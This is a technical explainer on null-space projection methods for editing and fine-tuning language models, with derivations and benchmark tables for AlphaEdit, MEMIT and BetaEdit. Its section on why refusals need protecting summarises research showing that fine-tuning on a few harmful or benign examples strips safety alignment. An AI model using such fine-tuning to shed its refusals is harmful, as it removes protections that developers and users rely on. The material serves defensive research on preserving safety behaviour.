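# Null-space constrained editing and fine-tuning of language models: protecting knowledge and safety behavior

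## How projecting a weight update protects chosen inputs

Null-space constrained editing and fine-tuning change a trained neural network, usually a large language model, while keeping its response to a chosen set of inputs fixed. A language model stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers called weights. Developers keep changing these weights after the main training to correct an outdated fact (model editing), train the model further on a task (fine-tuning), or try to remove toxic output. Because the model uses the same weights for everything else it does, correcting a fact about one country can damage its answers about another, and fine-tuning on arithmetic can make a chatbot answer requests it used to refuse.

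Before adding an update to a weight matrix, the developer projects it to remove every component that would act on the protected inputs. If the arithmetic is exact, the projected update leaves the matrix's output for those inputs unchanged while still changing its output for others. How useful this is in a real model depends on which inputs the protected sample includes and how approximate the projection has to be.

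### Layers, keys and values

A linear layer with weight matrix W maps an input vector x to Wx. Adding an update D to W makes the output (W + D)x = Wx + Dx, so the output at x changes by Dx. Each entry of Dx is the inner product of x with one row of D, and the method relies on the fact that Dx is therefore zero exactly when x is perpendicular to every row of D.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes one vector per token through a stack of layers. Here x is the vector that reaches a given matrix at one token position, so a single prompt contributes many such vectors to each matrix, and the model's answer contributes more.

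Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The feed-forward part applies one matrix, then a nonlinear function, then a second matrix, W. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) follows a common interpretation in which W stores keys and values. The vector k that enters W is the key, and the output v = Wk is the value. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "The latest Olympic Game", "was held in", "Paris". The key encodes the subject and the relation, and the value encodes the object. Editing the fact means finding an update D for which (W + D)k equals a new value. This interpretation may oversimplify what feed-forward layers do, but the algebra that follows only requires a key to be a vector that enters a matrix.

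### The null space and the projector

The keys that need protection form the columns of a matrix K, and the sampled inputs that produced them are called the preservation set. Editing methods commonly use 100,000 fact triples drawn at random from Wikipedia, which gives K 100,000 columns. The null space of K is the set of vectors u with uᵀK = 0, which are the vectors perpendicular to every key in the sample. Textbooks call this the left null space, but Fang and colleagues and most of the editing literature drop the "left". If every row of an update D lies in the null space, then DK = 0 and the outputs for the protected keys don't change.

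A matrix K with 100,000 columns is awkward to handle, so in practice one works with the uncentered covariance KKᵀ, which is computed without subtracting the mean. It has only as many rows and columns as the layer has input dimensions, and it has the same null space as K. If uᵀK = 0, then uᵀKKᵀ = 0. Conversely, if uᵀKKᵀ = 0, then uᵀKKᵀu = 0. This is the squared length of Kᵀu, so Kᵀu must be zero.

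The eigendecomposition KKᵀ = UΛUᵀ supplies a full set of perpendicular unit directions u₁, u₂ and so on (the columns of U), each with an eigenvalue λᵢ on the diagonal of Λ. The eigenvalues have a concrete meaning:

λᵢ = uᵢᵀKKᵀuᵢ = the sum, over all sampled keys k, of (uᵢ · k)²

So λᵢ measures how much the sample uses direction uᵢ, and an eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that no sampled key uses at all. Collect the directions with zero eigenvalues in a matrix U₀ and form

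P = U₀U₀ᵀ

This is the projector. Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part inside the null space and deletes the rest, so PK = 0. From that,

(W + DP)K = WK + D(PK) = WK

for any D whatsoever. A developer can get D by solving an equation for one fact or by running thousands of steps of training, and the outputs on the preservation set stay where they were. P does not depend on the new fact or the new task either, so one computation per layer is enough.

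### An example in three dimensions

For example, a layer might have three input dimensions and two protected keys, (1,0,0) and (1,1,0). Their covariance has rows (2,1,0), (1,1,0) and (0,0,0), with eigenvalues of about 2.62, 0.38 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction (0,0,1), and both keys have a third coordinate of 0, so P keeps the third coordinate of a vector and sets the first two to zero.

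Now suppose an edit should change the output for a new key, (1,0,1), by some vector r. Without projection, the smallest update that does this is r(½,0,½), a matrix whose first and third columns are r/2 and whose second is zero. But it also shifts the outputs for (1,0,0) and (1,1,0) by r/2 each, because the new key overlaps with both. The projected update is r(0,0,1), a matrix with r in its third column and zeros elsewhere. It still changes the output for (1,0,1) by r, but it leaves the outputs for (1,0,0) and (1,1,0) unchanged.

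AlphaEdit solves for the update with the projector already in place. This is necessary because solving without the projector and projecting the result afterwards would turn r(½,0,½) into r(0,0,½), and the new key would receive only half its change.

The same small example shows the limits of the guarantee. At an old key that was not sampled, such as (1,1,1), the output moves by the full r, just as it does at the edit's target. The unsampled key (0,1,0) is safe because it is the difference of the two protected keys, and the protection extends to every linear combination of them. For the same reason, no projected update can edit a fact stored under that key. A key slightly outside the span of the protected keys can be edited, but only with a large update. To move the output at (1,0,0.1) by r, the update has to be r(0,0,10), which moves the output at any unsampled key with a third coordinate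 of 1 by ten times r.

### Where the idea came from

The construction comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn tasks in sequence without access to earlier tasks' data and tend to forget those tasks. An older method, orthogonal weights modification, already projected updates away from previous inputs, but it relied on an approximate matrix inverse whose errors accumulate. In *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) instead used the null space of the covariance, which a running average can update without approximation after each task. Their algorithm, Adam-NSCL, takes the change proposed by the standard optimizer Adam at each training step and projects it, layer by layer, before applying it. They tested it on an image classifier, ResNet-18, that learned the hundred classes of the CIFAR-100 image dataset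 in ten stages. The classifier reached an average accuracy of 73.77%, against 68.89% for the older projection method, and its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 1.6 points on average. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) improved on Adam-NSCL's accuracy by 0.66 to 2.18 points on the same benchmarks. In an eight-domain test in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (2026), Adam-NSCL forgot more than a rival method, orthogonal gradient projection, at every matched subspace size. Language-model researchers adopted its method of computing the null space from the covariance.

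Wang and colleagues also proved that the network's output on the old data stays the same when every layer changes at once, if each layer's update lies in the null space of its old inputs. Training does not affect the raw input to the first layer, so that layer's outputs on the old data do not change. The second layer therefore receives the same inputs as before, and its own projector still applies to them. The same argument holds for each later layer and at every training step. The proof requires the product of each update and the old inputs to be exactly zero.

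They also had to show that a network under this constraint can still learn. A projected update never points against the original one, because the inner product of the two equals the squared length of the projected part. With plain gradient descent, a small enough projected step therefore lowers the loss on the new task, unless the whole gradient lies in the protected directions. Adam rescales the gradient to compute its step, so the proof does not strictly apply to the algorithm they ran, but they report that their training losses fell.

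### Thresholds and leakage

Real activations almost always have some component in every direction. When the number of sampled keys (100,000) is far larger than the layer width, their covariance matrix may have no zero eigenvalues. Users of the method therefore pick a truncation threshold and treat directions with eigenvalues below it as unused. Fang and colleagues set theirs at 0.01. Wang and colleagues kept every direction whose eigenvalue was at most *a* times the smallest one, with *a* set to 10 or 30 depending on the benchmark. These directions accounted for less than 5% of the sum of all eigenvalues in every layer the team examined.

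PK is now close to zero instead of exactly zero, so the projected update causes some change on the preservation set. This change is called knowledge leakage. If the projector keeps only directions with eigenvalues of at most τ, then the squared change in output, summed over all the sampled keys, is at most τ times the sum of the squared entries of the projected update. A larger update or a higher threshold τ therefore allows more leakage.

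Suppose the three-dimensional example has a third protected key, (1,0,0.05). The three keys now span the whole space, so no eigenvalue is zero and an exact projector would block every edit. But the smallest eigenvalue is only about 0.00125, so a threshold of 0.01 still treats its direction, which is nearly (0,0,1), as unused. The update that gives (1,0,1) its full r now also shifts the outputs for (1,0,0) and (1,0,0.05) by about 2.6% of r, in opposite directions, and leaves the output for (1,1,0) almost unchanged.

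A threshold can also be interpreted only if one knows how the covariance was scaled. Wang and colleagues divide by the number of samples, while the formula Fang and colleagues print is a plain sum. Over 100,000 keys, a limit of 0.01 on the sum allows an average squared component of one ten-millionth per key. The same limit on an average allows 0.01, which is 100,000 times more.

Wang and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying *a* from 10 to 50. On the ten-task CIFAR-100 sequence, the loose setting raised average accuracy from 73.77% to 75.03%, but the accuracy lost on old tasks grew from 1.6 to 2.98 points. On a harder sequence of 25 tasks, that loss grew from 6.05 to 11.57 points, and average accuracy rose slightly before falling below its starting value. A larger null space leaves more room to learn the new task but protects the old ones less. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library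 of continual-learning methods, lists the constrained update space as a limit on what Adam-NSCL and its nearest relative can learn.

Some methods use "null space" to mean something else. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives the protected subspace from the weight matrix, without sampling any inputs. It allows updates along directions that the original weights map to nearly zero. An input can still have a large component along such a direction, and an update there will then change the output. The method may work well in practice, but it does not give the guarantee above, because it does not ensure PK = 0 for any particular K.

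### Adapters, and two uses of one projector

Fine-tuning now often freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter is a product BA added to a frozen matrix W. If W has d columns, A has r rows and d columns, and B has r columns, with r much smaller than d. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual initialization, in which B is zero and A is random, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B. After training, the developer can merge BA into W, so the model runs no slower than before.

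An adapter is an update with D = BA, so the projector multiplies it on the right, giving W + BAP. The adapter responds only to input directions in the span of the rows of A, and P removes from each row its component in the span of the protected keys. Training can then change A and B freely without changing the protected outputs.

Researchers use this projection in two ways, which differ in what they put into K. In the first, K holds ordinary knowledge and the update changes the model's behavior, for example by correcting a fact, reducing toxic text or removing hazardous know-how. The concern is that K will leave out too much, because there is no list of everything a language model knows to sample from, and 100,000 Wikipedia triples cover only a small part of it. In the second, K holds harmful prompts and the update teaches a new skill, with the aim of keeping the model's refusals while it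 learns. GuardSpace, Zhang and colleagues' method, builds its projector this way. The requests a model should refuse seem easier to sample, with a few hundred prompts, than everything it knows. But in this second use, someone may be trying to get around the protection by rewording a request or supplying the training data.

### Why refusals need protecting

Chat models refuse harmful requests because developers give them extra training, known as safety alignment, which later training can easily undo. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed this in Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary, harmless collections of instructions and answers, also weakened refusals, though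 less. Zhang and colleagues trained a plain LoRA adapter on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with no unsafe examples, and the share of unsafe answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), the same kind of training on GSM8K caused substantial safety loss in the newer Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, again less than harmful data did. The highest figure for harmless data comes from speech. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), the success rate of attacks rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%, but a proximity filter had selected the training audio, so this is a bad case rather than a typical one.

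Researchers still don't know why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens alignment. Qi and colleagues offered two guesses: the model may forget its alignment as networks forget any earlier task, or training for helpfulness may pull against training for harmlessness. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several later proposals. Alignment may shape only the first few tokens of an answer, or sit in a sparse set of weights. The model may revert toward its pre-trained state because the pre-training data vastly outweighs the alignment data. Or the damage may depend on how similar the fine-tuning data is to the alignment data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the damage to a failure in a mechanism on the output side of the model that routes harmful requests to refusals. The forgetting explanation makes null-space training an obvious thing to try, because the method was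 developed to prevent forgetting. In principle, though, the projector does not depend on which explanation is right. If every layer's output on a harmful prompt is unchanged, the model begins its answer exactly as it did before.

### How the experiments keep score

Papers on fact editing report three main measures. Efficacy measures whether the edit worked, generalization whether it carries over to other wordings, and specificity whether it left other facts unchanged. The two most widely used datasets, CounterFact and ZsRE, are scored differently. CounterFact consists of deliberately false edits, such as moving Lower Assam, a region of India, to Romania, and ZsRE consists of questions and answers. The definitions below follow Fang and colleagues.

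| Measure | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Share of edits after which the new object is more probable than the old one | Share of edits after which the new object is the model's top answer |
| Generalization | The same comparison on a reworded prompt | The same test on a reworded question |
| Specificity | Share of prompts about different but related subjects where the correct object is still the more probable | Share of unrelated questions where the top answer is still right |

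The CounterFact scores compare two candidate answers, so a broken model can score near 50% by chance. In Fang and colleagues' results, the small model GPT2-XL had an efficacy of 50.80% and a specificity of 49.20% on CounterFact after 2,000 edits with an older method called MEND, but it scored zero on all three ZsRE measures. Even an unedited model can score well below 100%. Before any edit, Llama 3 (8B) has a specificity of 89.48% on CounterFact and 31.89% on ZsRE, so a ZsRE specificity of 32% after editing is what an undamaged Llama 3 would get. (Fang and colleagues describe ZsRE specificity as the share of answers that stay unchanged, but an unedited model would then score 100%, so the figure evidently counts correct answers.) Most experiments apply many edits to the same model one after another, which is called sequential editing, and take these measures at the end.

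The usual measure for refusals is the harmfulness score. Zhang and colleagues give the model malicious prompts that it did not see in training, run an automatic classifier over the answers, and report the percentage flagged as unsafe. Lower is better, but readers also need the accuracy on the new task, since a model that has learned nothing also keeps its refusals. Qi and colleagues use the same name for the average rating, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4 assigns to the answers. Other papers report an attack success rate, which is also a share of unsafe answers, but often with a language model as the judge and a different list of prompts. Two models that score 5% in different papers may therefore not be equally safe.

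## AlphaEdit: changing facts without touching sampled knowledge

AlphaEdit is a locate-then-edit method, one of a family that finds the layers where a language model looks up a fact and rewrites the weights there. Its two main predecessors, ROME and MEMIT, were designed to limit damage to existing knowledge by trading it off against error on the new facts. AlphaEdit replaces most of that tradeoff with a projector. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) named it one of three Outstanding Papers in 2025.

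### ROME: one fact at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores its facts. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every internal vector. Then they added noise to the subject's tokens, which usually made the model lose the answer, "Seattle". They repeated the noisy run with one recorded vector restored and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which accounted for up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention.

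They therefore edit a feed-forward matrix W in a middle layer, using the key k that enters it at the subject's last token. They compute k by averaging this key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. An optimizer then finds the output v that makes the model give the new object. A key computed this way depends only on the subject, although Fang and colleagues describe keys as encoding both the subject and the relation. Every fact about the Space Needle therefore shares one key, and v has to encode both the relation and the object. This is why the optimizer also tries to keep the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" unchanged.

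The last step is a least-squares problem with a constraint. As before, K holds the sampled keys, and C = KKᵀ is their covariance, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text. Let r = v − Wk be the change that the new fact needs. ROME looks for the update D that

minimizes ‖DK‖² subject to Dk = r

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. ‖DK‖² is the total squared change in the outputs for the sampled keys. The solution is

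D = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying by C⁻¹ divides the component of k along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so ROME's update already favors directions that the sample seldom uses. But it doesn't rule out any direction, and it satisfies Dk = r however much that changes the outputs for the other keys.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts in one pass

ROME breaks down when a developer applies it repeatedly. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it performed well up to 10 facts and got worse from 32 onward, according to Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their own method, MEMIT, stores many facts at once. The new keys form the columns of a matrix K₁ and the desired outputs form the columns of V₁, and MEMIT minimizes

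‖DK‖² + ‖(W + D)K₁ − V₁‖²

This is the trade-off between old and new knowledge in its plainest form. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, with a part for preservation and a part for memorization. ROME makes memorization an exact requirement, and MEMIT relaxes it to a squared error, which is what allows a closed-form solution for a whole batch. Setting the derivative to zero gives

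D = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

R holds the errors that the current weights make on the new facts. C₀ represents the old knowledge and is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of keys, multiplied by a weight that is typically 15,000. The old knowledge therefore counts as much as 15,000 average keys, regardless of the sample size. The derivation assumes that training left W as the best least-squares fit to the facts it already stores, which is a convenient idealization.

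For a single fact, by a standard matrix identity, MEMIT's update is exactly ROME's update multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. This s is large when k has a big component in directions where the old keys usually have small ones. If s is 9, the output moves 90% of the way to its target, and if s is 1, it moves only half of the way. MEMIT makes only part of the edit when the full edit would change the outputs for old keys too much.

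MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It edits them from lowest to highest, at each step dividing the remaining change equally among the layers not yet edited. Changing one layer alters the inputs of every later layer, so MEMIT recomputes the keys after each step.

The team inserted 10,000 false facts from CounterFact into GPT-J in a single pass. Efficacy reached 98.9% and generalization 88.6%, while specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, which applied the same edits one by one, ended at about 50%, or chance level, on all three measures.

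But corrections to a deployed model arrive over time, so its developer would have to run MEMIT repeatedly. Each run limits changes relative to the weights left by the previous run, so small changes to old outputs can add up across batches. C₀ also comes from the original sample, which doesn't include the facts that earlier batches inserted, so a later batch can overwrite them.

### From MEMIT to AlphaEdit

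Fang and colleagues start from MEMIT's objective. They build the projector P from the 100,000 Wikipedia triples and the threshold of 0.01, and replace D by DP everywhere. The preservation term becomes ‖DPK‖², which is zero if PK is zero, so they drop it. The optimizer no longer has to choose between old and new facts, and only the error on the new facts is left:

‖(W + DP)K₁ − V₁‖²

This objective has two defects. It contains no protection for the facts that earlier batches inserted, since those were not in the Wikipedia sample. And it usually has many solutions, because a hundred new keys determine the update along at most a hundred directions. Fang and colleagues therefore add a term for the keys of all earlier edits, Kₚ, and a ridge term, which charges for the size of the update:

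‖(W + DP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖DPKₚ‖² + α‖DP‖²

The number α sets the price of a large update. A projector satisfies PP = P and Pᵀ = P, so setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

DP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + αI) = RK₁ᵀP

and the update that AlphaEdit adds to W is

DP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + αI)⁻¹

Its factors do the following:

- R = V₁ − WK₁ has one column per new fact. If W already gives the desired output for a fact, that column is zero and the fact adds nothing to the update.
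- K₁ᵀP holds the new keys without the part that they share with the protected keys. A key inside the protected span becomes zero here, so the fact stored under it stays as it was.
- K₁K₁ᵀP corrects for overlap within the batch. Without it, two facts with similar keys would each receive the other's change on top of their own.
- KₚKₚᵀP shrinks the update along directions that earlier edits use. After every batch, the batch's keys join Kₚ.
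- αI guarantees that the inverse exists and keeps the update from growing without limit.

Every row of the update still lies in the null space after multiplication by the inverse, because the update also equals RK₁ᵀ(PKₚKₚᵀP + PK₁K₁ᵀP + αI)⁻¹P, which ends in P.

AlphaEdit protects its earlier edits less strongly than it protects the Wikipedia sample. The projector blocks any change to the layer's outputs for the sampled keys, apart from leakage, while the term ‖DPKₚ‖² only penalizes changes to earlier edits. AlphaEdit therefore still has to balance preserving earlier edits against fitting new ones, as MEMIT does for all the knowledge it tries to preserve.

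When there is only one new fact and no earlier edit, the formula reduces to

DP = r(Pk)ᵀ / (‖Pk‖² + α)

In the three-dimensional example, the key (1,0,0.1) lay just outside the span of the protected keys, and moving its output by r required the update r(0,0,10). With α = 0.01, AlphaEdit's update is r(0,0,5), which moves the output by only half of r. The ridge term therefore limits the harm that a large update could do at unsampled keys, but it leaves some edits incomplete.

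ROME and MEMIT divide the new key's component along each eigenvector of the covariance by the eigenvalue, whereas AlphaEdit multiplies it by 1 or 0. The results barely differ if a few directions are almost unused and all others are heavily used. In the version of the example with the third protected key (1,0,0.05), ROME's update for (1,0,1) is r(−0.025, 0.025, 1.025), and the projected update without a ridge term is r(−0.026, 0.026, 1.026). The methods differ more when many directions have intermediate eigenvalues. ROME and MEMIT then make small changes along directions the sample uses, and these can accumulate over many batches, while AlphaEdit makes none. AlphaEdit is less careful below the threshold, because it treats a direction with eigenvalue 0.009 the same as one with eigenvalue zero.

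### Two thousand edits in sequence

Fang and colleagues applied 2,000 edits each to Llama 3 (8B), GPT-J and GPT2-XL, in twenty successive batches of 100. They scored the models after the last batch, so an edit from the first batch counts as successful only if it survived the nineteen that followed. In the table, the scores after editing are theirs. The specificity scores of unedited GPT-J and GPT2-XL come from *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), which also reproduced AlphaEdit's efficacy, generalization and specificity at this scale.

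| Dataset and model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Llama 3 | 98.90% | 94.22% | 89.48% | 67.88% |
| CounterFact, GPT-J | 99.75% | 96.38% | 83.41% | 75.48% |
| CounterFact, GPT2-XL | 99.50% | 93.95% | 78.05% | 66.39% |
| ZsRE, Llama 3 | 94.47% | 91.13% | 31.89% | 32.55% |
| ZsRE, GPT-J | 99.79% | 96.00% | 27.53% | 28.29% |
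| ZsRE, GPT2-XL | 94.81% | 86.11% | 24.97% | 25.88% |

AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT is most striking on Llama 3 with CounterFact, where its efficacy was 98.90% and MEMIT's was 65.65%. The test compares two candidate answers, so chance is 50%, and MEMIT's score is closer to that than to 100%. MEMIT's specificity also fell to about 52%, so its edited model had trouble with both old and new facts.

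On GPT-J the difference in efficacy nearly disappears, with MEMIT already at 98.55% and AlphaEdit adding 1.2 points. AlphaEdit's benefit therefore depends heavily on the model. One possible reason is that MEMIT was developed and tuned on GPT-J, including its weight on old knowledge, but the comparison can't confirm that.

AlphaEdit did improve GPT-J's specificity, which was about 64% after MEMIT's edits and 75.48% after AlphaEdit's. In MEMIT's own experiment, editing 10,000 facts in a single pass left GPT-J's specificity at 73.7%, higher than after MEMIT edited 2,000 facts in twenty batches. So repeated editing seems to do more damage than the number of facts, and AlphaEdit mostly prevents that extra damage.

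The comparison with MEMIT doesn't isolate the projector's effect, because AlphaEdit also has the term for earlier edits, which directly addresses the sequential problem. Fang and colleagues report that adding the projection alone to other editing methods improved most of them, by 36.4% on average. This is decent evidence that the projector helps by itself, but an average over several methods and measures doesn't show how much each of the two changes contributed to the gain on Llama 3.

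The AlphaEdit experiments also covered general abilities, since a model could pass the fact-editing measures and still be worse at everything else. After up to 3,000 edits, the models took six standard tests: judging the sentiment of a sentence, recognizing paraphrases, deciding whether a sentence is grammatical, two tests of whether one statement follows from another, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Models edited with AlphaEdit scored close to the original models, while the scores of models edited with older methods dropped as the edits accumulated.

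### What the proof covers

The algebra in *AlphaEdit* establishes that (W + DP)k = Wk for one edited matrix W and any vector k in the span of the sampled keys. The abstract describes a proof of a broader result, that the edited model's output stays the same when someone queries it about the preserved knowledge. That result requires several further conditions.

Leakage has to be small enough to ignore, and the sampled vectors have to cover every position in the query. The edited matrix acts on all the tokens of a prompt, including the words after the subject, and attention carries changes at those positions forward to the answer. If K has one column per triple, taken at the subject's last token, the guarantee does not cover the outputs at the prompt's other positions. Sampling every position would close this gap. Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit also edits several layers. Wang and colleagues' argument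 for changes in many layers applies here only if the products are exactly zero and the sample covers every vector that reaches each edited layer.

Facts outside the sample have no guarantee at all, and the specificity score measures exactly such facts. Suppose an edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player, an example that Meng and colleagues use to explain the measure. A specificity prompt then asks about Kobe Bryant, and the model passes if it still gives basketball a higher probability than baseball. Let k be Jordan's key and x Bryant's. By the formula for a single fact, the output at x moves by

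r(kᵀPx) / (‖Pk‖² + α)

If Bryant's key x is in the sample, Px is zero and editing Jordan's sport doesn't affect Bryant's. If it isn't, Bryant's sport is protected only to the extent that Px is perpendicular to the projection of Jordan's key. Two basketball players probably have similar keys. The projector removes whatever their keys have in common with the Wikipedia sample, but it can't remove a similarity that lies in the null space.

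The fall in specificity from 89.48% to 67.88% on Llama 3 means that on about one in five prompts, net, the model now prefers the false new object to the correct one for a subject that no one edited. This doesn't contradict the proof, whose assumptions don't cover those subjects, but it shows that AlphaEdit doesn't leave all other knowledge unchanged. A user who wants to correct facts about some athletes is likely to care about the others. Specificity doesn't test the proof itself. That would require comparing each edited matrix's outputs on the sampled keys before and after editing.

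The drop in specificity could come from the resemblance between related keys, which AlphaEdit doesn't protect against, or from leakage that affects everything a little. The ZsRE results are weak evidence for the first cause. ZsRE's specificity questions are unrelated to the edits, and widespread leakage should have damaged those answers too, but the scores didn't fall for any of the three models. The evidence is weak because Llama 3 gets only about a third of these questions right before editing, and damage to an answer that was already wrong doesn't lower the score.

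AlphaEdit also preserved general abilities such as sentiment and grammar tasks. The proof doesn't explain this, because those tasks, like Kobe Bryant, aren't necessarily in the Wikipedia sample. The most likely explanation is that the sample's 100,000 keys span most of the directions that ordinary text uses, so much unsampled text also happens to fall inside the protected span. This is an empirical pattern that may hold for some kinds of text and fail for others.

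AlphaEdit also computes the projector P only once, from the unedited model. Because of leakage, each batch of edits can slightly shift the keys that reach later layers, but P is still based on the original model's keys.

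## Ten thousand edits: BetaEdit and the replication of AlphaEdit

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit's effect on general abilities up to 3,000 edits. In 2026 two other teams tested it up to 10,000, and both found that it broke down on Llama 3 (8B) before reaching that number. They disagree about when the breakdown happens and how severe it is, partly because they edit and score differently.

### How small leaks add up

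AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate. The covariance of a layer's inputs normally has no zero eigenvalues, so AlphaEdit treats those below a threshold as zero. Sugawara and Okada (2026) report in *FedAlphaEdit* that this threshold is 0.01 in Fang and colleagues' paper but 0.02 in their released code.

In the three-dimensional example, suppose the protected keys are (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (0,0,0.1). The third direction now has an eigenvalue of 0.1² = 0.01. That is below 0.02, so the projector still keeps the third coordinate, and the update r(0,0,1) still passes through it unchanged. But each such update moves the output for (0,0,0.1) by 0.1r. After 100 of them the output has moved by 10r, ten times as far as a single edit moves its own target. A threshold below 0.01 would protect this key completely and leave no direction in which to edit. (The total reaches 10r only if all the updates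 push the output the same way. If they pushed in random directions, most of the changes would cancel and the total would be about the size of r.)

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, a paper accepted at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, measured this effect in a real model. Their measure of knowledge leakage is

‖(W + D)K − WK‖ = ‖DK‖

where D is the sum of all the updates so far and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the covariance is a plain sum over the sampled keys, the bound on leakage from a truncated projector becomes ‖DK‖ ≤ √τ‖D‖, where τ is the threshold. In the example, the bound is √0.02 × 100‖r‖, or about 14‖r‖, and the actual leakage is 10‖r‖. So there are two ways to hold leakage down, a lower threshold or a smaller total change to the weights.

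Across 2,000 edits to Llama 3 on CounterFact, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often larger than that of MEMIT, which has no projector. This can happen because MEMIT penalizes any change to an old output, including a small change along a seldom-used direction. AlphaEdit omits that penalty because the projector was supposed to make it unnecessary, so in directions below the threshold, only the ridge term and the penalty for disturbing earlier edits limit an update.

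### Why protecting old edits protects everything else

In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, the penalty on earlier edits preserved general knowledge as well as the edits. Without it, an editor's efficacy was zero after 2,000 single edits, and the model scored 10% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. With it, efficacy was 95.6% and the MMLU score was 59.8%, about the same as before editing. The penalty covers only the edited facts, so it is harder to see why the exam knowledge survives too.

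Liu and colleagues explain it by the total size of the weight change. The squared size of a sum of updates is the sum of their squared sizes plus twice the inner product of each pair (the sum of the products of their matching entries). A hundred updates of size 1 add up to size 100 if they all point the same way, but only to size 10 if they are mutually perpendicular. The penalty steers each new update away from the keys of earlier edits, which makes the inner products smaller. They prove that, for MEMIT-style updates, the accumulated change is always smaller with the penalty than without it.

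The theorem assumes that the edits are non-conflicting, meaning that no two updates have a negative inner product. This is meant to exclude edits that undo each other, such as moving France's capital to London and back, but it excludes much more. A single-fact update is an output change r times a row vector x, so the inner product of two of them is (r₁·r₂)(x₁·x₂), which can easily be slightly negative for unrelated edits. With 10,000 edits there are about 50 million pairs, and the assumption must hold for all of them. The theorem also concerns only the size of the weight change, and the link from there to exam scores rests on measurements, which are fairly persuasive. Three other ways of shrinking the updates (doubling MEMIT's weight on old knowledge, replacing the keys of past edits with random ones, and deleting the smallest entries of each update) slowed the growth somewhat but made the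 edits less successful.

### BetaEdit

BetaEdit makes two changes to AlphaEdit. It puts back the preservation term that Fang and colleagues had dropped, so that the objective for one batch is

‖(W + DP)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖DPK‖²

plus the ridge term and the penalty for earlier edits. The number λ sets the price of leakage. In the example, the update for the key (1,0,1) changes from r(0,0,1) to r(0,0,1)/(1 + 0.01λ), if one ignores the ridge term. With λ = 100, the new key gets only half of its intended change, and the protected key (0,0,0.1) moves by 0.05r instead of 0.1r. This is the trade-off between old and new knowledge that the projector was meant to remove, although it now applies only to the directions below the threshold. In a test with 5,000 edits to Llama 3, λ values of 0 and 10 left efficacy and specificity near zero, while 10,000 gave high specificity at the cost of efficacy.

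The other change is to the projector. BetaEdit computes it from

C = λKKᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ

where Kₚ again holds the keys of all earlier edits, and keeps the directions in which C has eigenvalues below 0.02. Past edits thus get the same kind of protection as the Wikipedia sample. Since the formula multiplies KKᵀ by λ, the threshold of 0.02 is also much stricter than it is in AlphaEdit. Recomputing the projector is slow, so BetaEdit refreshes it only every 1,000 edits.

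Liu and colleagues applied edits one at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new object was the model's top answer. They also ran MEMIT with the penalty for earlier edits, so their version of MEMIT is stronger than the one Fang and colleagues compared with AlphaEdit. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT with penalty | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
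| Llama 3 (8B) | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 5,000 | 85.3% | 0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |

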